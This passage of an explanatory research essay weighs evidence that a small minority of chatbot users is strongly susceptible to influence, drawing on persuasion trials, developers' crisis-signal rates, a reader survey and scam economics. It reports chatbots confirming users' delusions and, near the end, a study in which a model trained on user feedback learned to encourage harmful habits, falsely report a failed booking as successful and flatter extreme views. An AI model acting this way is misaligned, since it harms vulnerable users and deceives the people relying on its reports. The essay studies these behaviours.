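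Shen and colleagues gave 1,035 people everyday questions to discuss with an assistant, which sometimes had a hidden aim such as making the user dependent on it. Across the conditions with a hidden aim, harmful or benign, the mean shift towards that aim was 5.8 points but the median was only 2. So half the participants hardly moved or moved the other way, while some moved much further than the mean. Telling the assistant about the participant's personality made no difference on average. The researchers suspect that individual differences matter but "appear to be masked at the group level".

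Their data allow a rough check. If the hidden aim had moved a tenth of the participants by 50 points and the rest not at all, the mean effect would have been 5 points, not far from the actual result, but the standard deviation would have risen from 22 to almost 27. It was 22.1 with a hidden aim and 22.05 without one. This is evidence against a large group of strong responders, and it fits Coppock's finding that people respond to persuasion by similar amounts. But the check can't detect a group as small as one in 1,000, because chance alone could easily change the standard deviation by a full point in a study of this size.

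Of these experiments, one about conspiracy theories best demonstrates premise 2. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points in the first group and fell by 12.1 in the second, and the sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. But these averages do not show that 16% of the people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

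Large shifts were thus more common toward the truth than away from it, which is reassuring, though the scale may account for part of the difference. Participants started at about 55, so a typical person could fall 55 points but rise only 45. The result also doesn't show that 7% of people are susceptible to false theories. Costello and colleagues had no control group, since earlier studies had found almost no average change in people who talked about something unrelated. But an average of zero can include large changes in both directions, so a few participants might have moved 40 points even after an unrelated conversation. The same people might also barely move if they repeated the experiment with another theory. In a later experiment in the series, one participant went from 49% confident that the government spreads chemtrails to 99%, then down to 10% after a second conversation corrected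 the false claims. This participant may be unusually easy to persuade, or may have had no firm opinion on chemtrails.

Researchers can publish the distribution of their results with almost no extra work, because they already have every participant's answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), for example, reports that participants' beliefs didn't change in 22.1% of cases. If researchers published such figures for both groups in every persuasion trial, anyone could pool them to look for a rare group of strong responders.

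### The sceptical case

Many people doubt that a chatbot can reliably manipulate anyone into doing something serious, and research on older forms of persuasion supports that doubt. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 40 field experiments found that contact from political campaigns had a negligible persuasive effect in American general elections. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 political advertisements in 59 experiments, and the average advertisement changed opinion of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Asking for a small favour before a large one, a well-known sales technique, has an average correlation with compliance of about 0.16, so it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether people agree.

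Chatbot results can look similar once participants have to act. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, talking to the model clearly changed what people did with real money only in the financial scenarios, where about a dollar was at stake. Sceptics conclude that a malicious person or a misaligned AI could not count on talking someone into a crime or a dangerous favour, and that safety researchers should work on other threats.

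This conclusion is sound for the median person and for brief attempts at persuasion, but the susceptible-minority claim is about neither. The word "reliably" matters because a manipulator who needs one particular bank official to approve a transfer has little use for a method that works on one person in 10,000. If any user will do, however, a chatbot with the same success rate across ChatGPT's weekly users would affect 120,000 people. The sceptical argument therefore works well against threat models with a chosen target, but much less well against those in which anyone who responds is enough.

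Most of the older experiments also test only one advertisement, one visit or one request. A careful sceptic will reserve judgement about people who confide in a chatbot every day for months, because few controlled studies have examined them. But the lack of studies is not evidence that some of these people respond strongly.

### The case for averages

Even if averages miss a few people who respond strongly, those few may not account for most of the harm. In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Epidemiologists call this the prevention paradox. In one of his examples, each mother under 30 was very unlikely to have a baby with Down syndrome, but there were so many of these mothers that they had about half the affected babies.

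The condition for a minority to produce most of the cases is easy to derive. Let *p* be the minority's share of the population, *a* the risk to each of its members and *b* the risk to everyone else. The minority's cases are in proportion to *pa* and the majority's to (1 − *p*)*b*. The minority therefore produces more than half of them only if

*a*/*b* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left side is the relative risk, which is how many times more likely the harm is for a member of the minority than for other users. It has to exceed 99 if the minority is 1% of users, and 999 if the minority is 0.1%.

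Suppose that 10,000 of a million users are susceptible, and that everyone else has a one in 100,000 risk of harm. There will be about ten cases among the other 990,000. If the susceptible users have 50 times the risk, or one in 2,000, there will be five cases among them, and two thirds of all cases will be among people not considered susceptible. If they have 200 times the risk, or one in 500, there will be 20 cases among them, which is two thirds of the total.

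Relative risks that high are rare in medicine. Smoking, one of the most powerful risk factors known, raises the risk of lung cancer about 15 to 30 times. A trait with an effect that large would have to occur in at least 3% of users for people with the trait to account for most of the cases. A larger group could account for most of them with a much lower relative risk. About 28% of the young adults in Buck and Maheux's survey scored as being at high risk of psychosis, and a group of that size would need a relative risk of only about 2.6. People looking for a tiny, extremely susceptible minority may therefore be overlooking a large, moderately susceptible one.

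The threshold is easier to reach than it looks for harms that most people are practically immune to. The relevant risk is the risk the chatbot adds to the base rate, which may be almost zero for many users. If a chatbot can cause delusions only in people predisposed to psychosis, their relative risk is infinite and they account for every case it causes, however few they are. A slight change of opinion about taxes could happen to anyone, so the majority will nearly always account for most of the total effect. Nobody has measured where serious harms from chatbots fall between these extremes. The hospital records from Denmark and Tennessee can't show this because they cover only people who were already psychiatric patients.

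Rose also gave a reason to expect that averages will often reflect what is happening at the extremes. With Simon Day, he showed in 1990 that populations with a higher average blood pressure, weight or alcohol intake also have more people with extreme values, because the whole distribution tends to move together. Suppose that suspicion of other people follows a bell curve, and that the 1.35 people in 1,000 who are more than three standard deviations above the mean are dangerously suspicious. If a chatbot makes everyone more suspicious by a tenth of a standard deviation, 1.87 people in 1,000 will be above that same threshold, an increase of 38%. Nobody in this example is unusually susceptible to the chatbot, and a trial with about 1,600 ordinary people in each group would have a good chance of detecting the rise in average suspicion.

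Some evidence suggests that chatbots affect people broadly. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 10.7 points, compared with a control conversation, even among participants whose trust in AI was well below average. Averages are also harder to misread than individual results. A researcher who searches a dataset for unusual people will always find some by chance. When Hackenburg and colleagues re-estimated each human persuader's effect without adjusting for chance, three estimates were nominally better than the AI's, but about 16 would be expected by chance alone. Researchers looking for susceptible listeners have the same problem, so they need to say in advance what would count as finding them.

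### Studying the fringe directly

Misinformation researchers have already had a version of this debate. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (*Nature*, 2024), Ceren Budak and colleagues argued that commentators had exaggerated how much false content the average person sees. Exposure was low for most people and concentrated in a narrow fringe strongly motivated to look for it. They still urged researchers and platforms to focus on that fringe, where consumption is highest and real-world harm most likely.

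The parallel is useful but incomplete. Budak and colleagues described people who see far more false content than others, but who don't necessarily respond more strongly to each piece of it. The chatbot equivalent would be someone who talks to a chatbot for eight hours a day, and whose beliefs may change a lot only because of the amount of exposure. The people in the social media research also sought the content out, so they may already have held extreme views. Even so, the advice to sample from the extremes applies to chatbots as much as to social media, and it avoids much of the problem of trial size.

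Epidemiologists who study a rare disease usually start with people who already have it rather than with a trial. They choose similar people who don't have the disease and compare what each group was exposed to beforehand. Such a study could compare the chatbot use of a few hundred people in a first episode of psychosis with that of others of the same age and background, instead of waiting for a few dozen cases among 47,000 volunteers. People may use chatbots more because they are becoming ill, so the researchers would need dated conversations from before the first symptoms. Patients could donate their own logs, but only the developers have enough conversation records to count rare events across all users.

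## What developers' rates of crisis signals show

According to premise 3, even a small share of strongly responsive users amounts to many people when hundreds of millions use one system. The closest thing to a count of them is a count of crisis signals, which are conversations or messages that a developer's software flags as possible signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal intent or unhealthy attachment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such counts.

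### OpenAI's three estimates

The 0.07% figure for psychosis or mania is one of three estimates that OpenAI published in October 2025.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

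The row on suicide uses different definitions for users and messages. A user counts only if they had a conversation with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, but a message counts if it contains explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent.

The rows can't be added up, because some people show more than one sign. The total number of people is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all. The press has sometimes missed this. Landymore, in *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*, wrote that 2.4 million people were confiding in ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That is twice OpenAI's figure and equals the sum of the suicide and attachment groups.

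The message shares give a rough idea of how much these users talk about the crisis. If users who show signs of psychosis or mania write as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages shows the signs (0.01 ÷ 0.07). If they write five times as many, about one in 35 does. Many of them may therefore use ChatGPT mostly for other things.

OpenAI warned that all three estimates may change and that later measurements might not be comparable. Its later updates have not replaced them. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives no new crisis rates, and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, calls high-risk cases rare without saying how rare. In August, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the 0.15% rate from the previous autumn, multiplying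 it by 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people. This assumes that the rate stayed the same while 100 million people joined and OpenAI changed the model.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, measured how long they used ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% of teenage users spent more than three hours in a row on it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Those long sessions may matter more for susceptibility than the average of under 15 minutes a day, but a long session could be spent on homework. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, attributes much of the gap in knowledge to deliberate opacity by the large technology companies.

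### False alarms

When a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI makes this point in a footnote and says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

Suppose that 0.05% of users are in a crisis. The classifier, the software that sorts conversations, flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99.95% of everyone else (its specificity). Out of a million users, 500 are in a crisis, and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also wrongly flags about 500 of the other 999,500. With about 900 people flagged in all, the developer would report a rate of 0.09%, nearly twice the true one, and only about 44% of the people flagged would be in a crisis.

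The share of flagged users who are real cases depends heavily on the specificity. At 99.99%, there would be only 100 false alarms, and 80% of flagged users would be real cases. At 99.9%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and only 29% of flagged users would be real cases. OpenAI's announcement does not give the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, or state whether the published rates are corrected for false alarms.

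A specificity of 99.95% per user is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because each user sends many messages and any of them could set off the classifier. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that 700 million users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 per user. A classifier that misread one message in 50,000 would wrongly flag about 0.05% of people who send 26 messages, but 1% of people who send 500. Heavy use could then look like a risk factor for psychosis even if it had no effect.

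The rates could equally be too low. The classifier in the example misses 100 real cases, and no classifier can find people who never mention what they are going through. So the figure of 560,000 could be off by a factor of two or more in either direction. Premise 3 still holds, at least about vulnerability, because even if three quarters of the flagged users were false alarms, 140,000 people would remain.

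### Anthropic's study of Claude

Anthropic's study comes closer to measuring influence than OpenAI's rates, which describe users, because it also assesses what the chatbot said to them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions and actions.

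No person read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded plainly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely: the user's vulnerability, attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and habit of treating it as an authority. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries that don't identify anyone.

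Severe potential for reality distortion, where Claude confirms a delusional belief or presents invented information as fact, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate of severe potential for reality distortion, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

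The word "potential" matters because these ratings describe the conversation, not its effect. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. For beliefs, a sign might be a user who tells Claude "you've opened my eyes", or who ends a relationship because of a conspiracy that Claude has confirmed. For actions, the sign was usually regret, as when someone sent a message that Claude had written and soon wished they hadn't. They found such signs for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and for actions in 0.018% (about 270).

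They regard these as probable underestimates, since people who regret something rarely go back to tell the chatbot. But the figures could also be too high. Suppose a man who has thought for years that his neighbours are spying on him tells Claude about it, Claude agrees, and he writes that it all makes sense now. A rater who sees only that conversation may conclude that he adopted the belief there. The study has no record of what users believed beforehand and no comparison group, so the 0.048% is evidence that influence occurs but doesn't measure how much.

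The accuracy checks also leave some room for error. Opus's rating was within one step of a human's in over 95% of cases, but on a four-step scale that counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". The study grouped about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. About 1,140 were severe (0.076% of 1.5 million), so some 6,000 were moderate. Mistaking one in 20 of those for severe would add 300 to the severe count. The first filter wrongly removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. It also deliberately removed those in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study provides little evidence about people who might harm others.

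The conversations fit the amplification loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed. Claude seldom made things up. It much more often endorsed what the user already suspected, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user came back with a larger claim. Most groups of conversations about distorted beliefs escalated in this way. Conversations involving moral verdicts or requests for ready-made messages tended to stay at the same level.

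All four amplifying factors were associated with more potential and actual distortion. This seems to support premise 1, since the beliefs or actions of more vulnerable users seemed to change more often. However, the same model rated both vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a conversation may have scored high on both just because it was dramatic.

Users seem to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down by users, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations that led to actions users regretted received a lower share than average. Users who have come to believe something false have no reason to complain, so a developer who relies on ratings will learn about actions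 users regret but not about their delusions.

Training on human preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training, using 360 prompts written to invite bad answers. Picking the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones. That is less worrying than the raw thumbs-up data, but a scoring model that doesn't score such replies lower won't fix the problem.

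In the same rated sample, disempowerment potential increased over the year to late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. The increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. As better models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, so personal conversations make up more of the rated sample.

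### Why the rates can't be compared

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar figures but measure different things. OpenAI's is the share of users who seem ill in a given week, regardless of how well ChatGPT answers them. Anthropic's is the share of conversations in which Claude seems to reinforce a false belief, whether or not the user is ill.

A rate can vary greatly depending on whether developers count users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week of ten messages each, and one person expresses a delusion in three messages of a single conversation. The rate for that week is 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations or 0.003% of messages.

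To turn a rate per conversation into a rate per user, one needs to know how many conversations the average user has (*n*) and how many flagged conversations each affected user has (*k*):

rate per user = rate per conversation × *n* ÷ *k*.

If Claude's users averaged ten conversations a week, the 0.076% of conversations affected could come from 0.76% of users having one each that week, or from only 0.015% having 50 each. Sharma and colleagues treated every conversation separately, so the number per affected user is unknown. A few people who talk to Claude all day about a conspiracy could account for a large part of the total.

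The two services also have different mixtures of conversations. About 40% of Claude's were about software development. Fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any kind of distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude even if it gave identical replies.

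### Would they have been ill anyway?

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still reject the worry about influence. Among 800 million people, some will be in a mental health crisis in any given week. Someone who opens ChatGPT during a manic episode counts towards the 0.07% even if the chatbot answers perfectly. On this view, the rates reflect people who would have broken down anyway, and the press is wrong to read them as Landymore did, as an insight into psychosis "being caused by ChatGPT".

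National surveys show how much distress to expect. England's 2014 Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey found that about 0.7% of adults had had a psychotic disorder in the past year. In the United States, the 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health found that 5% of adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year and 1.4% had made a plan. The rates for psychosis and suicide planning are nine or ten times OpenAI's, but the surveys cover a year and OpenAI's estimates cover a week, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy.

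The two can be put on the same footing by asking how many weeks of the year an affected person would have to show signs. If that number is *w*, then

weekly share = yearly share × *w* ÷ 52.

For suicide plans, a yearly share of 1.4% matches OpenAI's weekly 0.15% if *w*, the number of weeks a year in which an affected person mentions them to ChatGPT, is about 5.6. For psychosis, a yearly share of 0.7% matches OpenAI's 0.07% if *w* is about 5.2. So if people with a psychotic disorder used ChatGPT like everyone else and mentioned their symptoms to it in about five weeks of the year, OpenAI would find its 0.07% even if the chatbot had influenced nobody.

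Five weeks is plausible, but so are two and ten. The populations also differ, since ChatGPT has users worldwide and the surveys cover England and the United States. OpenAI's first category includes mania, which the English figure for psychotic disorder largely leaves out, and its second category covers possible intent as well as plans. Survey interviewers ask people directly, whereas ChatGPT users have to bring the subject up themselves. In Buck and Maheux's survey, young adults at high risk of psychosis were about twice as likely as others to use AI several times a day, so people with symptoms would probably be overrepresented among chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on them. The comparison therefore shows no sign of excess illness among ChatGPT's users, but it is too rough to rule it out.

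Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and estimated that about 26.6 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 213,000 of 800 million people would develop one in a year, or roughly 4,000 a week. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, many of them will have been using it shortly beforehand. Reporters could therefore find many alarming cases even if chatbots were harmless.

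But by the same arithmetic, ChatGPT could cause many first episodes without detectably changing the weekly rate. Suppose it increased the number of first episodes by 5%, or more than 10,000 extra people a year. If each of them showed signs for eight weeks, they would add about 1,600 people to the 560,000 in a typical week, an increase of 0.3%. OpenAI's estimate is nowhere near precise enough to detect that. So although the sceptic is right that these rates don't demonstrate influence, they aren't evidence against it either.

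### Conduct towards people in crisis

One reply to the sceptic is that a chatbot can harm these people whatever brought them to it, just as a doctor who sets a broken leg badly does harm even though he didn't break it. If hundreds of thousands of people with possible psychosis talk to ChatGPT in a given week, its answers could make many of them better or worse. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* quotes the psychiatrist Keith Sakata, who wants clinicians to ask about AI use as they ask about alcohol or sleep. Drinking and lost sleep can both aggravate psychosis in someone who already has it.

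Hawaii Public Radio reported on a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in early 2025. For months she had confided in ChatGPT, which she used as a therapist, while her parents, her best friend and her human therapist didn't know how bad things were. The report doesn't show that the chatbot caused her distress, but she apparently told no one else, so its replies mattered a great deal.

This reply establishes that developers owe such users careful treatment and that it is reasonable to plan for harm to the users themselves. It is weaker support for the claim that a minority of users is especially susceptible to manipulation. People in distress may be no easier to steer than anyone else, and someone who is severely depressed or deeply suspicious may be harder to steer. Even if they are easier to steer, a chatbot can steer them towards help. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems,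 hopes that more of them will now get professional help, or get it earlier.

How much harm the chatbots' conduct does also depends on how often they answer badly, and published figures on this are limited. OpenAI says that an update cut undesirable replies in such conversations by at least 65%, but does not say how common they had been. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in crisis. It reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to an obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less obvious ones, such as role-play about suicide. Simulations can show how a model tends to behave but not how many real people it has harmed.

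### A reader survey

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to count cases of harm directly. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, he reports a survey of his readers, who agreed to take part without knowing the subject. He asked whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. The 4,156 responses described 77 cases.

To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. The respondents would then know about 623,400 people, and 77 cases among them would be a rate of about one in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he rounded this to a yearly rate of one in 10,000.

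Few of the cases were healthy people who had suddenly lost touch with reality. Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to sort and seemed at least loosely to fit. In 19 of these, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 they had some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen people had only become somewhat eccentric, for instance by deciding that the AI had "awoken". Six had no known risk factors and seemed fully psychotic. Because they made up a tenth of the 60, Alexander put the strict rate at one in 100,000 a year. The hospital records from Tennessee suggest a similar pattern, in which existing symptoms worsened far more often than healthy people became ill.

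Alexander checked his method by asking readers how many people close to them were called Michael or had an identical twin, and the answers gave rates close to the real ones. This tests only whether readers can estimate the size of their circle. Although people know their friends' names, they generally don't know whether a friend secretly has delusions. If each reader would have noticed psychosis in only 30 of the 150 people in their circle, the same 77 cases would imply a rate of about one in 1,600.

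Alexander's estimate has other weaknesses, several of which he lists himself. His readers are richer, better educated and more interested in AI than most people, and two of them may have described the same case. One Astral Codex Ten reader objected that he should have asked how many of these friends and relatives used chatbots at all, since the rate among users would be higher if many didn't. The strict rate also rests on only six cases. Chance alone could easily produce six cases if the true average were anywhere from about two to 13, so even if everything else were right, the true rate could be about a third of his estimate or about twice as high.

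The respondents also decided for themselves that AI was involved, so the sceptic's objection applies here too. If about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year anyway, Alexander's strict rate equals one in 27 of those cases. A few people who used a chatbot heavily but fell ill for other reasons could account for the entire rate.

Alexander offers the number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate where no other existed, and it is useful as one. For every billion users, it implies 10,000 cases a year by the strict definition and 100,000 by the loose one. Both figures are tiny compared with the number of people who show crisis signals, but they are large enough for premise 3 if even a fraction of these cases wouldn't have occurred without a chatbot.

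### Data that would separate presence from influence

Developers could check when the signs first appear. If most flagged users sound delusional in their first conversations, their delusions began before they used the AI. If the signs usually appear after weeks of ordinary use, the AI may have influenced them, although an illness can also begin during those weeks by coincidence. OpenAI could also publish how many flagged users it flags again the following week. Without that figure, a weekly rate of 0.15% could mean that the same 0.15% of users are flagged all year, or that different users are flagged every week, for a yearly total of 7.8%.

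A comparison between versions of a chatbot would be stronger evidence. A developer that is about to release a less sycophantic model could give it to a random group of users some weeks before the rest, then see whether fewer of them show crisis signals. Nobody would get a worse chatbot than they already had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall from a rate of 0.07%, the developer would need about 2.13 million people in each group. A university couldn't recruit that many people, but each group would be only 0.2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. False alarms would make a difference harder to detect, but they wouldn't create one if they were equally common in both groups.

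Crisis signals alone would still be a poor measure of the result, because they depend on what people choose to tell the chatbot. If the new model were colder, some users might stop confiding in it, and the signals would fall even though users were just as distressed. A warmer model might get more people to talk about suicidal thoughts they already had, and so look more dangerous than it is. The developer would also have to survey a random sample of both groups about their sleep, beliefs and mood, and follow up those who agreed to share their medical records.

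## How susceptible users are reached

According to premise 4, an influence can reach susceptible people without anyone knowing in advance who they are. They may seek out a chatbot and keep using it. Someone may word a message so that almost only susceptible people reply. A model may also learn during training to treat them differently from other users.

### Who stays and who confides

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of ChatGPT and also studied its ordinary users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence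 on the chatbot and compulsive use.

Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, barely more than the minimum, but individual averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. People who spent more time with it ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier answers.

The trial can't show that heavy use caused any of this, because participants chose how much time to spend beyond the minimum. Someone having a bad month may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

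Premise 4 depends less on what heavy use does to people than on who the heavy users are. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) searched the trial's conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or expressing affection. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more of these cues. The researchers also searched the conversations of about 6,000 of ChatGPT's heaviest voice users outside the trial. Even in this group, most people showed most kinds of cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

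Comparing the trial with ordinary use gives more direct evidence of self-selection. On the live service, most cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where people couldn't choose between voice and text, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people choose voice when they want an emotional conversation and text when they want help with something like a spreadsheet. The two analyses counted cues slightly differently, but that alone probably wouldn't reverse such a large difference.

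Time spent also depends partly on the product. Participants with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those with text. Participants were randomly assigned, so the voice itself probably caused the difference. A developer can therefore lengthen conversations without trying to attract any particular group, and the people who stay longest may still be unusual.

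Self-selection doesn't sort people very precisely. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is susceptible, and that susceptible people are 2.2 times as likely as others to be heavy users, as the high-risk group was in Buck and Maheux's survey. About one heavy user in 450 would then be susceptible. That is more than double the share among all users, but almost all heavy users would still not be susceptible.

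A chatbot that flatters everyone can harm susceptible users without identifying them, and they may get more flattery because they stay longer. But they may also stay because the chatbot helps. In a week-long experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants were less lonely after each daily session with a companion chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the control group, though on four of the seven days it was significantly lower after the chatbot. A lonely person who returns every evening may be getting a small benefit, becoming dependent, or both.

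### Why scammers send implausible messages

Someone who wants to exploit susceptible people has to pick them out, unlike a chatbot that flatters everyone, because time spent on the wrong people is wasted. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this problem for email fraud. He starts by asking why scammers mention Nigeria at all. The classic scam email offers a share of a West African fortune in return for help moving it, and it is so notorious that the word "Nigeria" warns most readers. Yet 51% of the emails on a website that collects them name Nigeria, even though scammers make up their stories and could just as easily claim to be in Switzerland.

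Herley argues that the email is meant to put people off. It costs almost nothing to send, but each reply begins a long correspondence that takes the scammer's time. He wastes the most time on people who write back for two weeks and then become suspicious. A ridiculous story deters such people at the start, leaving the most gullible to reply.

Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of a conversation with someone who doesn't pay. Talking to everyone is profitable only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which is the same as

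*d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer profits only when the gain from each is more than 99 times the cost of a failed conversation. Herley guesses that one person in 10,000 or fewer would fall for the Nigerian scam, so the gain would have to be at least about 10,000 times the cost.

Suppose a scammer can reach a million people, of whom 100 would each pay him $2,000. He can send either a plausible email, which gets replies from 80 of the 100 and 1% of everyone else, or an outlandish one, which gets replies from 40 of the 100 and 0.01% of everyone else. The table also shows what would happen if he could hold a conversation with all million people. All these numbers are invented, apart from the one in 10,000.

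| Approach | Payers in conversation | Others in conversation | Profit at $20 per failed conversation | Profit at 2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to everyone | 100 | 999,900 | −$19.8 million | $180,000 |
| Plausible email | 80 | 9,999 | −$40,000 | $159,800 |
| Outlandish email | 40 | 100 | $78,000 | $79,998 |

At $20 a conversation, the outlandish email is the only one that makes money, although it loses 60 of the 100 possible victims. At two cents, it is the worst of the three, and the best approach is to talk to everyone, which is profitable as long as at least one person in 100,000 would pay.

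A language model that handles the correspondence could make conversations with potential victims much cheaper, though Herley wrote before such models existed and his paper can't show what they cost a scammer today. If conversations did become cheap, scammers would reach more victims and would have no reason to keep the absurd story, which protects most readers by warning them off. They could open with something ordinary and find out later who is susceptible.

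One of Herley's suggested defences would also become weaker. He proposed wasting scammers' time with decoys, which are people or programs that reply but never pay. In his model, this works very well when victims are rare. For one type of scammer he considers, cutting the density of victims to a tenth reduces the number of victims found about a thousandfold. But decoys hardly matter if each one costs the scammer two cents instead of $20.

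Some of a scammer's costs don't fall when conversations become cheaper. Herley points out that criminals who steal bank passwords still need people to move the money. Conversations also carry a risk of exposure, which his model leaves out. Suppose one failed conversation in 1,000 leads to a report, and each report costs the scammer $1,000 in closed accounts, adding an average of $1 to each conversation. Talking to everyone would then be profitable only if more than one person in about 2,000 were a victim. At one in 10,000, the scammer would need a filter again. Making it easier to report a suspicious chatbot could therefore also protect people who would never report one.

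In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), Herley later gave the general rule that criminals who attack a large population for money need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people they attack or an efficient way to find the right targets. Cheap conversation keeps costs down in this way. Finding the right targets is hard when victims are rare, because a scammer learns to recognise victims from past examples and has few of them. A popular chatbot has far more conversations to learn from, and its training may reward it for telling users apart even if nobody intends this.

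### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested this possibility with simulated users. Their early result is still the clearest demonstration of learned targeting, in which a model learns to treat users who seem susceptible differently from the rest.

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In the setting that matters most here, it played a therapy chatbot. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written tens of thousands of user profiles, each with some background and a message about a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. The training then repeated four steps:

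1. The chatbot replied to a batch of these messages.
2. A second copy of Llama, playing the user, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the replies as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down.
4. They adjusted the chatbot to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely.

The researchers trained the model in rounds until the simulated users' ratings stopped rising. At first, all these users were "gameable", meaning that a chatbot could get positive feedback from them through harmful behaviour. In the therapy setting, they gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged the behaviour they were struggling with. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage this behaviour, although it had almost never done so before.

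Three other settings produced different kinds of harm. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. When users were unsure whether to try something risky, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

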